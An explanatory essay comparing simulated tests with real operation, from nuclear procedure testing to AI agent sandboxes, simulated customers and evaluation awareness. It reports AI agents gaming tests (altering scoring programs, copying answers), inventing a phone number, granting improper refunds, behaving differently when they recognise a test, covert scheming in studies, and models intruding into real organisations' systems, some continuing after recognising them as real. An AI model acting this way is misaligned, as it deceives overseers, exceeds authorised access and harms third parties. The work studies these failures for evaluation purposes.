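Boring and colleagues want to find two kinds of fault in procedures. The first is a procedure that fails even when the operator follows it perfectly, perhaps because its writer didn't allow for a particular equipment failure. HUNTER can search for these faults by introducing failures while the virtual operator makes no mistakes, so the results depend on the plant model rather than on a theory of human error. The second is a step that real operators are likely to get wrong. Searching for these steps is more speculative because it depends on how well the program imitates people.

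The researchers propose checking how well HUNTER imitates operators by adjusting it to match their performance in one simulated accident, then comparing its predictions with their performance in a different one. This is a sensible test, but the article reports no results from it. Even a good result would show only that HUNTER predicts how people behave in simulators, not in real plants.

Boring and colleagues describe HUNTER as a screening tool that picks out scenarios for human crews to try. They think that once researchers have calibrated it for a plant, a HUNTER evaluation may sometimes make studies with operators unnecessary. They point out that those studies are limited too, by the number of people and the choice of scenarios.

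Leaving out real operators would still be risky. A virtual operator makes only the kinds of mistake its designers provided for, whereas a real one may read an ambiguous sentence in a way nobody expected. Five hundred runs also share a single model of human behaviour, so they resemble one crew repeating a drill more than 500 different crews. In the valve example, HUNTER would simply open V-214 in the software. If HUNTER finds a fault, the plant has good reason to rewrite the procedure or test it with a crew, but clean runs are weak evidence that the procedure is ready to use.

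### How realistic emergency exercises are

Nuclear plants also hold exercises that involve far more people than the control-room crew. Every two years, each American plant responds to a simulated accident with local and state authorities. The NRC evaluates the plant's workers, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates the outside organisations. Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks these exercises have considerable value. An inspector can read each procedure and interview the person responsible for it, and still miss a gap between one person's task and the next.

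But he argues that the exercises are too convenient. Organisers schedule them many months ahead, so the main responders aren't on holiday, and hold them during working hours on weekdays, when everyone is easy to reach. The exercises almost always end within a few hours. A real accident can begin at night without warning and continue long after the first team needs to sleep.

Lochbaum suggests removing one or two of the main responders to see how their substitutes cope. He notes that stand-ins who had missed the rehearsal took part in the Millstone test. Organisers could also hold some people at the entrance to imitate staggered arrivals after a night-time call, or change shifts three or four hours into the exercise. These changes would cost little and would test handovers and substitutes directly, but they would test fatigue much less well, because someone held at the entrance during the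 day is still rested.

A 2011 revision of Appendix E to 10 CFR Part 50, the federal regulation on emergency plans, addresses a related problem by requiring plants to vary their exercises over an eight-year cycle and to avoid scenarios that participants have learned to anticipate. The revision was already in force when Lochbaum made his criticism in 2016. Changing the accident makes it harder for participants to prepare the right answers, but if they know the date months in advance, they can still prepare for that day.

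## Where an AI agent's test environment departs from real work

Tests of AI agents can be easier than real work, just as an emergency exercise held on a known date in working hours is easier than a real accident. The simulated customers are patient and clear, the tools respond immediately, and nobody loses money when the agent makes a mistake. A test environment can also make the work harder, for example by marking a correct answer wrong. To predict how an agent will perform, a tester needs to know where the test environment differs from the real setting and whether each difference raises or lowers the score.

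### The comparison with robots

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* attributes the gap to the four channels described earlier and pairs known robotics problems with their software counterparts. The last column of the table below adds invented examples for the refund agent.

| Channel | Robots | AI agents | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy or blocked sensors | Typing errors, irrelevant text, other languages | A customer writes in Chinese |
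| Action | Motors that respond late or imprecisely | Tools with similar names or overlapping functions | Two refund tools, one of which also closes the account |
| Transition | Movement that differs from the simulation | Timeouts, partial failures, incomplete data | The payment system stops responding halfway through a refund |
| Reward | A score that omits part of the real goal | Costs and delays that the score ignores | The refund is correct but takes 200 paid look-ups |

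According to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), robot simulators tend to give the robot perfect information about its surroundings and to assume that its actions take effect instantly, whereas real machinery takes time to move.

The article's main worked example for agents concerns language. When a customer writes in Chinese, an agent may understand the request and choose the right tool, but fill in the tool's settings in Chinese when the software accepts only English. In a study of multilingual tool use that the article cites, the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, while that of Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. A shop with mostly Chinese-speaking customers that tested only in English would therefore choose Qwen, even though GPT-5 made fewer errors in Chinese.

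These figures compare two versions of a test, so they don't measure the gap between a test and deployment. The article is a research agenda, and it leaves open whether larger models will close such gaps without special training.

The comparison with robotics is useful as a checklist, but it fits imperfectly in several ways. Roboticists usually train a controller in the simulator, and many of their remedies change that training. For example, in domain randomisation they vary conditions such as friction or lighting so that the robot learns to cope with all of them. Training an agent with many kinds of payment failure may make it more reliable in the same way, but the shop still can't predict the agent's error rate without knowing how often the real payment system fails.

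The four channels are hard to separate when an agent deals with people. A customer's message is something the agent observes, the customer's reaction is part of how the world responds, and the customer's satisfaction is part of what counts as success. An unrealistic simulated customer can therefore distort three channels at once. Unlike a robot's warehouse floor, a customer may also argue with the agent or try to trick it. An AI model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.

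Agents are easier to test than robots in one respect, because a sandbox can run the shop's actual order software on a copy of its records, while a robot simulator has to imitate the real floor. The hardest parts to imitate for an agent are then the customers and any outside systems the shop can't copy.

### Simulated and real customers

Much of the evidence on simulated customers comes from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles shop orders or airline bookings. Another AI model plays the customer, following written instructions. The agent passes if the final database matches the expected one and its replies contain the required information.

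In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first varied only the model that played the customer, while the agent, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, attempted the same 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% with the newer Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed the simulated customer between two versions of an agent could easily mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent. The newer model may have been a more capable customer, or it may have seen the tasks in its training data, and Seshadri and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

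The researchers then replaced the simulated customer with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed all five runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

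These errors partly cancel out. The simulated success rate averages 50% across the six levels because of how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks, and the rate with American participants was 45.2%. Those averages are less than five points apart, but within levels the two rates differed by about 15 points on average. A shop whose customers mostly bring tasks of one difficulty level could therefore get a much worse forecast than the overall averages suggest. Subtracting a fixed number of points would not fix the forecast, because the simulated rate is too high at some levels and too low at others.

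Chance may explain part of the result for the hardest tasks. An agent that solves a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so the agent would probably have solved some of the "0%" tasks occasionally, even with a simulated customer. Chance is less likely to explain the overestimate at 60%. The agent's average over all the shop tasks was above 60%, so repeating the runs should, if anything, have raised the success rate.

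The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the customer and 24.5% to the agent. For simulated customers, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and might neglect how it handles people who misunderstand or leave things out.

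The experiment itself may have caused some of those failures with human participants. Real customers usually know what they want, but the participants were acting out somebody else's request, and one who forgot an item on the instruction sheet could make the agent fail. They are probably still closer to a shop's customers than any simulated customer is.

A single simulated customer can't show differences between groups of real customers. In the American results, the agent succeeded at 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 participants in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

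*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found a more consistent bias with a newer agent, GPT-5.2, on both shop and airline tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People were often blunt, and about 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer. GPT-4o was also polite three times as often. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start, so the agent didn't have to ask for them.

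The researchers tried to fix this by telling the simulated customer to behave more like a person, using one model on 50 tasks. Some features of its messages became more human, but its average error in predicting the agent's success rose from 18 to 29 percentage points. This was one small trial, so better instructions might still help. Four models that others had specially trained to imitate users or sound human had the opposite bias, and agents did worse with them than with people. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following complex instructions.

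They recommend using simulated customers to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This seems a good use of a limited budget. For the refund agent, the shop should use its own customers for the second step if it can, since both studies used recruited participants playing a part.

### Tools and consequences

Sandbox tools usually return clean, correct answers. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* recommends adding timeouts, incomplete data and misleadingly similar tools, then measuring how much each lowers the score. The details of a failure matter as much as its frequency. Suppose the real payment system sometimes sends the money and then times out before confirming it. An agent that retries will pay the customer twice. In a sandbox where a timeout always means that no money was sent, retrying is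 the right response, so the test would reward the behaviour that causes double payments in real use.

The starting state can also make test results misleading. Testers normally reset the database before each case, while a real shop's records contain duplicate accounts, half-finished refunds and notes left by other staff. If an AI model simulates a tool's replies, the history it generates may also be tidier than the real one.

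How realistic the sandbox needs to be depends on what the tester wants to show. Singh and colleagues argue that a platform's fidelity has to be judged separately for each claim, by how well the platform reproduces the features that matter to that claim. With a payment system that moves no money, a tester can see which account the agent chose, but not whether the bank would have rejected the transfer or what the agent would have told the customer the next morning.

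A pass rate also doesn't distinguish failures by their consequences. A refund agent that gives up and one that refunds twice the correct amount both fail the task, but only the second loses the shop money. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents, one that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of a project.

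Kirgis and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on τ-bench's airline tasks, some of which have the simulated customer press for an exception to company policy. The two models had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline whose customers often push for exceptions would therefore have good reason to prefer Gemini. The comparison uses only 13 tasks, so the factor of four is approximate.

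### Checking scores against logs

Kirgis and colleagues found these lapses through log analysis, which means examining the record of an agent's run. The record includes the agent's instructions, each tool call and its reply, any reasoning the model wrote down, the work it submitted and the grader's decision. A tester can use this record to check whether a pass reflects the skill under test and whether a failure was the agent's fault.

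Agents sometimes pass tests by taking shortcuts. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents found the answers to security challenges in online blogs, copied a bug fix from the project's later history, or changed the scoring program so that it reported success. In real work, the answer won't be online and the fix won't exist yet. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a finding that project maintainers would have rejected half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench, a well-known test of software repair.

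*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports a case in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. A scoring rule that checks only the final database will pass such an agent whenever the correct response is to change nothing, even if the agent never explained the refusal to the customer.

Other failures come from the test set-up. The agent may lack a tool it needs, receive contradictory instructions or give a correct answer that the grader rejects. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, a grader that accepted too narrow a range of numbers lowered the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 by 17%.

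To see how far such faults can distort a score, Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which more capable agents did worse. They gave each log and the official answer to AI models, hiding the grade, and asked whether the agent should have passed. They then checked every task by hand. Half of the tasks turned out to be flawed:

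- In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy given to the agent.
- In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database or the grading contained an error.

The measure was the share of tasks that an agent would pass five times out of five. Removing the 25 flawed tasks from the original 50 raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. Both percentages amount to about ten tasks, so the score rose because there were half as many tasks and almost none of the passes had come from the flawed ones.

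The search was designed to find undeserved failures, so the corrected score may still include undeserved passes. But the faults look real. After finishing the work, Kirgis and colleagues learned that another team had already reported many of them.

Asking customers doesn't settle whether the agent succeeded either. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passes. Some of the disagreement must come from flawed tasks. But customers also can't see the database, and one who talks the agent into an improper refund may be satisfied. The shop needs both kinds of judgment and a way to investigate the cases where they differ.

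Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests would not make log analysis unnecessary, because nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. This seems right, given how many shortcuts have surprised the people who wrote the tests. A more serious objection to log analysis is that long logs need AI models to read them, and these models make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing a precise rule for each behaviour and comparing the AI reader's judgments with people's on logs not used to write the rule. If the tester is looking for something rare and disastrous, such as a deleted database, the rule should miss as few cases as possible, because false alarms are easy to check by hand.

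Careful scoring can't repair an unrealistic conversation. Caban points out that graders who all agree may be judging a distorted input. Caban also proposes that losses of validity compound. If 70% of the valid signal survives the choice of tasks, 80% survives the simulation and 75% survives the scoring, 42% is left. The calculation is only a warning, because nobody knows how to assign such percentages and errors can also cancel out, as they did in the averages of Seshadri and colleagues.

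### Open-world evaluations

A tester can avoid many of these problems by giving the agent a real task. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term open-world evaluation for a long, messy real-world task that researchers study closely in a small number of runs. The agent usually works with live services or people, and a person may step in when it meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill under test. The researchers judge the result mainly from the logs. In an earlier example, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small office shop with real customers, stock and money.

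Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. To publish it, the agent had to write a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded after one avoidable intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 went on developing the app, and almost all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

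The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number to give Apple's reviewers. A sandboxed copy of the form might have accepted any number of the right length, and the run would have looked flawless. The sandbox would probably also have left out the expense of waiting for the review, because a simulated review can finish at once.

This realism makes the results hard to repeat or compare. Apple's reviewers may treat the next app differently, and the information available online keeps growing, so the same task a year later is a different test. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the variation between runs of one agent may exceed the difference between two agents. Human help also makes it harder to tell how much the agent achieved alone. Experts have to read logs that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and they may still miss something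 important.

One success shows that the agent can do the task under favourable conditions. Like Millstone's successful rehearsal, it gives very little evidence of how often a success would be repeated. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and see the main value of such runs as early warning of what agents may soon do widely. The runs can also show developers what a sandbox has left out. After the App Store run, for example, a tester could add a check for invented contact details to a cheap test and repeat it hundreds of times.

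### The same light at different moments

Household devices make it possible to run the same case many times in both a simulator and the real setting, which neither τ-bench nor the App Store run provides. In the *SimVerity* study, Zhan and colleagues ran matched tasks in SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, and in a real home where a camera monitored the lights. Before each session, they checked that the camera could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one, and they rejected the session if sunlight or dusk made the difference too small.

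Each run went through four checks. The commands followed a fixed plan in the main set of 240 light trials, and an AI agent planned and issued them in another 32. The simulator passed every check in the table, so each number is a count of false clearances.

| Check | Fixed plan (240 trials) | AI agent (32 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| The command was complete when the software returned | 240 | 32 |
| The software reported the correct state at the chosen moment | 20 | 4 |
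| The camera saw the correct state at the chosen moment | 42 | 12 |
| The light was correct once everything had settled | 0 | 0 |

Every light ended up in the right state, but the camera recorded 42 brief failures, all in checks made within a quarter of a second after a command to switch a light off. In five trials of an earlier pilot with a single light, the check came a tenth of a second after the off command. All five passed in the simulator, but the camera showed the light still on each time.

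The result therefore depends on when the tester checks. SimuHome's developers had seen a similar effect inside the simulator, where waiting three seconds before scoring raised one agent's success at changing lights from 44% to 62%, even though the agent hadn't become any better at the task.

The 17.5% figure is not a useful failure rate, because a light that stays on for another quarter of a second harms nobody. A test should check the result at the moment a person or the agent's next step relies on it. If the refund agent tells a customer that the refund has been sent, the test has to check whether it had been sent by then. A payment system may accept a refund at once and reject it overnight, and a test that stops at the acceptance will count that rejected refund as a success.

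Waiting isn't always enough if the tester relies on what the software reports. When somebody switched on a television in the home without using the software, the software still listed it as off more than two and a half minutes later. In a second home, some software reported changes up to half a second before the devices made them. Other software in that home and in an office waited for a device to confirm each change, and its reports produced no false clearances. It therefore helps a tester to know whether a system waits for confirmation before reporting a change.

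### Predicting false clearances

Checking every device at every moment would take too long, so Zhan and colleagues tried to predict where the failures would occur. They ran nine calibration sessions with 586 trials and grouped the results by the kind of check, the stage or direction of the action (such as switching on or off) and the route that the command took. For a group with n passes, of which k failed on the target system, they set

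predicted risk = (k + ½) / (n + 1)

Four failures in ten passes give a predicted risk of 41%, and no failures in ten give 4.5%. The half added to the failure count keeps the forecast for a small group from being exactly zero.

The researchers then locked this risk profile so they couldn't adjust it to fit later results. They tested it on a route they had never measured on physical devices, in which a door sensor triggers a lamp. The passes to be checked came from the home's real control software connected to virtual devices, a closer stand-in for the real home than SimuHome. The table gives the average squared error of each forecast, so lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if a failure occurs and 0.09 if it doesn't.

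| Forecast | First 3 sessions | Next 8 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Past failure rates by route and time of check | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Detailed timing records for each device | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Relying on the test pass gave the worst forecast in both sets. The forecast based on the profile was more accurate than the one based on route and time in all eleven sessions, because it also took account of what each check measured and whether the light was switching on or off. Early failures when switching off were common on both the old routes and the new one.

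In the second set, though, the timing records beat the profile in seven of the eight sessions. The researchers had controlled the light with curtains for that set. They suggest that memorising each device works best in steady conditions, and that the profile works better when conditions change. The results fit this idea but don't test it properly. The eight sessions were all on one day and six of them produced identical results, so eleven wins are weaker evidence than they sound. In practice, a developer who can measure the actual devices should do so, and use a profile like this one for cases nobody has measured yet.

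### Why a second simulator didn't help

Another way to look for false clearances is to run the same cases in a second simulator and investigate any disagreement. Zhan and colleagues tried this with S5-HES, another smart-home simulator, using 160 light trials for which they already had camera results. The two simulators agreed on every case that both could evaluate, but they both passed the same lights that the camera showed in the wrong state.

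Requiring a light to pass in both simulators lowered the observed failure rate slightly, but only because 40 trials dropped out. With SimuHome alone, 30 of 160 passes (18.75%) failed on camera, compared with 21 of 120 (17.5%) with both. The second simulator, S5-HES, detected no failures, and because it advances in steps of a tenth of a second, it couldn't evaluate the 40 trials that needed an earlier check.

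Two tests provide independent checks only if they make different mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem in separately written programs that fail on the same inputs. Simulated customers may have it too, since two AI models can both be more patient than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* acknowledges that a result is less likely to depend on one model's quirks when several simulated customers agree, but doesn't accept such agreement as a substitute for testing with people. Testers need at least some measurements from the real setting to find an error that all the simulators share.

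### Clear, abstain or escalate

Zhan and colleagues turn each comparison into one of three decisions. They clear a simulator's pass when evidence from the real setting supports it. They abstain when that evidence is missing or unreliable. They escalate when cases that passed in the simulator have failed in the real setting, to expose the problem before deployment. Each decision applies only to one check, at one moment, on one route to the device.

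The light trials can lead to clearance, escalation or abstention. The settled state is a candidate for clearance because the simulator and the camera agreed in all 240 trials. But by the formula for a run with no failures, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.2%, or more if the trials weren't independent. The state a tenth of a second after switching off is a case for escalation. The researchers abstained on the order in which several lights changed because the camera took pictures too slowly to show it.

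AI agents create another reason to abstain, because they may not carry out the planned test. One agent took the expected action in only 23 of 32 trials. In the other nine, it did something different six times and nothing three times, so there was no matching pair of results to compare. When the researchers kept the agent's program but changed the AI model and the service that ran it, every action matched the expected one. They can't say which change was responsible. A tester who dropped the unmatched trials would judge the agent only on those where it behaved as expected.

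The same decisions would apply to the refund agent. The shop might clear the choice of account after comparing sandboxed refunds with real ones, and escalate the confirmation message if customers received it before the bank had accepted the payment. It would have to abstain on overnight refunds if it had no reliable record of what happened to them, even if the sandbox results looked good. Abstaining is useful only if the shop then treats the question as open rather than as a pass.

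The evidence for predicting false clearances comes from 132 trials covering one home and one new route. The researchers could run the same procedure in an office and a second home, but they didn't test the risk profile or the agents there, and the cameras were too slow for judging the brief failures. These results don't show how common such failures are in other homes.

The devices were also harmless. Zhan and colleagues chose lights because nobody can safely let a real burner fail repeatedly to measure how often a simulator misses the failure. A heater or lock may respond at a different speed and report its state differently, so the rates measured on lights may not apply to them.

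## Agents that recognise tests, and tests that reach real systems

Unlike a household lamp, an AI agent may work out that it is being tested, because it reads its instructions and explores its surroundings. Evaluation awareness is an AI model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. If the agent then behaves differently, its test results are weak evidence of how it will treat real customers.

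*EvalDetectBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for measuring evaluation awareness, points out that a model can behave better or worse in a test than in real operation. It may behave well because it thinks somebody is checking, or badly because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences.

### How recognition distorts a result

Suppose that when customers press the refund agent for money the shop doesn't owe them, it pays 1% of them if it takes the conversation for a test and 10% if it takes it for real. Suppose also that it recognises 99% of test conversations and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests.

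| | Taken for a test (1% improper refunds) | Taken for real (10% improper refunds) | Overall rate of improper refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 99% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Live shop | 5% | 95% | 9.6% |

Running more tests would only measure the 1.1% more precisely. In 1,000 sandbox conversations, the agent would think about ten were real, and it would have a 35% chance of handling all ten correctly. To reweight the results, the shop would have to know which conversations the agent had recognised as tests. The ten it thought were real might also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being the simplest requests.

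Recognition can even distort a comparison between two agents, which is usually the easiest kind of claim to support. If the old agent recognised only half of the tests but otherwise behaved exactly like the new one, it would make improper refunds in 5.5% of sandbox conversations. The new agent would look five times better without being any safer in the shop. Recognition wouldn't affect the result if an agent gave in equally often whether or not it believed it was being tested.

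### Three measures of recognition

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways that can give very different answers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper that OpenAI published in June 2026, applied three measures to its model GPT-5.2:

- **Detection when asked.** A separate copy of the model reads a finished transcript and decides whether it comes from a test or from ordinary use.
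- **Unprompted recognition.** A monitor, which is another copy of the model, reads the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while working and checks whether it concluded that somebody was evaluating it.
- **Metagaming.** Another monitor checks whether GPT-5.2 reasoned about the process that would oversee or judge its work.

They compared ordinary ChatGPT conversations with traditional tests and with replayed conversations, in which the model is given the opening of a real conversation and writes a new reply. The traditional tests included tests of scheming (secretly working against instructions), reward hacking (getting a high score by an unintended shortcut) and ability in coding, mathematics and research questions.

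| Source of transcripts | Detection when asked | Unprompted recognition | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
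| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector labelled almost every traditional test correctly, but this shows only what the model can do when asked whether a conversation is a test. The detector often relied on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

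The second measure is closer to what a tester wants to know, because nobody prompts the model to think about tests. But it counts only what the model writes down. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may write reasoning that is harder to follow, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions. A low score could then mean either that a model didn't notice the test or that it noticed but didn't write that down. The zeros for the ability tests are less surprising, because this monitor looked specifically for recognition of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

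The 26.80% for scheming tests also comes almost entirely from one of the fifteen tests. That test is about sabotaging a safety evaluation, and it supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an evaluation in 43.68% of that test's transcripts, but in less than 2% of those from the other fourteen tests combined. The subject of the task may have prompted these mentions.

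An agent can metagame without concluding that it is being tested, because people also check work in real use. A coding agent might wonder which automatic checks its program has to pass, whether a tester or a real user asked for it. The measures can disagree sharply. On a set of literature questions, the detector identified 99.66% of transcripts as tests, but the monitors found no unprompted recognition of a test and no metagaming.

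The replayed conversations came close to the real ones on all three measures. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing openings from its own past conversations. A developer with an unreleased model has to use an older model's conversations, which might look less natural to the new one. The comparison also covered ChatGPT conversations, and a convincing replay may be harder to make for an agent that uses many tools.

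### Format and internal signals

Models' detection of tests may partly reflect the format of the prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It scored each model on how well it separated test transcripts from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The best model scored 0.714, below the 0.819 that an earlier study reported for people.

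They then gave 32 models prompts in which format and purpose varied separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and two models that had beaten chance on the first set dropped to about 0.5 because they had mostly been recognising the format. Such a model might misclassify a test as real use if it were written as casual chat, and could also misclassify a real customer's request as a test if it were worded like an exam question.

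A model's internal activity can also differ between tests and deployment without any mention of the difference in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open-weight models. The classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7 at each model's best layer. This doesn't show that the information affects what the models do. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests treating evaluation awareness as several partly related phenomena rather than a single property that a model has or lacks.

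### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Williams and colleagues asked monitors to rate, from 0 to 100, how much GPT-5.2's thoughts about oversight had influenced its decisions. The average rating was 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 50.5 in the scheming tests, compared with 0.08 in real conversations. These ratings are suggestive, but a monitor reading the reasoning can't tell what the model would have done without those thoughts. To find that out, researchers have to change what the model believes about oversight while keeping the task the same.

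Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* in September 2025. They altered models' written reasoning about whether the situation was a test. Making the models more aware of a test reduced covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and making them less aware increased such actions. The researchers had also trained OpenAI's o3 model with a new method, which cut its rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. They couldn't rule out that some of this improvement came from the model recognising the tests, so the rate in real use may be higher than 0.4%.

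Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different statements about the situation attached. Another AI model judged whether each reply complied.

| Statement added to the request | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

The drop from 18.0% to 13.2% fits the idea that models behave better under test, but compliance fell slightly further when the researchers described the situation as real. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes these models more careful. The experiment shows that framing changes behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a model's belief that it is being tested.

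The effects also varied widely. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording produced a statistically significant change. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B. In a separate experiment on a small DeepSeek model, with 2,587 matched pairs of prompts, calling a task hypothetical reduced firm refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. Clear compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the answers that stopped being firm refusals became ambiguous.

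Nayan and colleagues also altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test, mainly in two small Gemma models. This changed the models' behaviour on three tasks, whereas random alterations did not. This is more direct causal evidence because the prompt's wording stays the same. But none of their 37 models had more than 32 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the most capable models. Across models, only one of the 15 correlations between their measures was significant: models better at detecting tests tended to be less resistant to changes in how a request was framed. Because the other measures were so weakly related, Nayan and colleagues conclude that no single awareness score reliably predicts how safely a model will behave in deployment.

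The shop could run a similar experiment by giving the refund agent the same improper requests in two sandboxes. One would have obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called Test User 1, and the other would have ordinary names and records. If the agent granted many more improper refunds in the realistic version, the shop would know that its usual results were too favourable. Equal rates would be some reassurance, but the agent might have recognised both sandboxes as tests.

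### The comparison with trainee operators

Operators in a nuclear simulator expect an emergency and know that they can't damage a reactor. An agent that has noticed it is being tested is in a similar position, and in both cases a more accurate copy of the equipment doesn't fully remove the difference from real operation.

Every operator in a simulator knows that it is a simulator, so researchers can treat that knowledge as a fixed condition of the test. An agent's belief about whether it is being tested may change between runs or partway through one, and the tester has to infer it. The belief may also have a different kind of effect on agents than on operators. Expecting trouble mainly makes operators more alert, and they still aim to keep the reactor safe. The Apollo Research and OpenAI results suggest that an agent's belief can change whether it follows the rules.

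Researchers can replay a real conversation with an agent without announcing the test, repeat it thousands of times and intervene on the agent's reasoning, none of which they can do with an operator. An agent can mistake the real system for a simulator, which an operator at work is very unlikely to do.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described tests in which this had happened. The company had given its Claude models a standard security exercise, in which the participant has to break into another machine and find hidden information. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and the environment was supposed to have none. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the environment, had misunderstood each other, and the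 machines were connected to the internet.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident in July. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted successfully hadn't noticed anything.

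The three models involved reached different conclusions about their surroundings:

| Model | What it took its surroundings to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. | Continued |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | It considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was still in a simulation. | Continued, affecting 15 real systems |
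| Internal research model (one run) | It treated its targets as simulated for most of the run, then concluded that one was real. | Stopped |

Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that its plan would be wrong if the internet was real. It then took several details, including the 2026 date on the systems, as signs that the environment was staged, and it never reconsidered. *EvalDetectBench* warns that a model may behave worse because it believes it is in a simulation, and this run fits that warning. A single run can't show that the belief caused the behaviour, but the model's reasoning makes this plausible.

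Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had given the models false information. That seems fair for the early part of each run, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic also concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed, and would probably have alerted a human participant. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents with different tasks are not a controlled comparison.

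### A sandbox that had passed its checks

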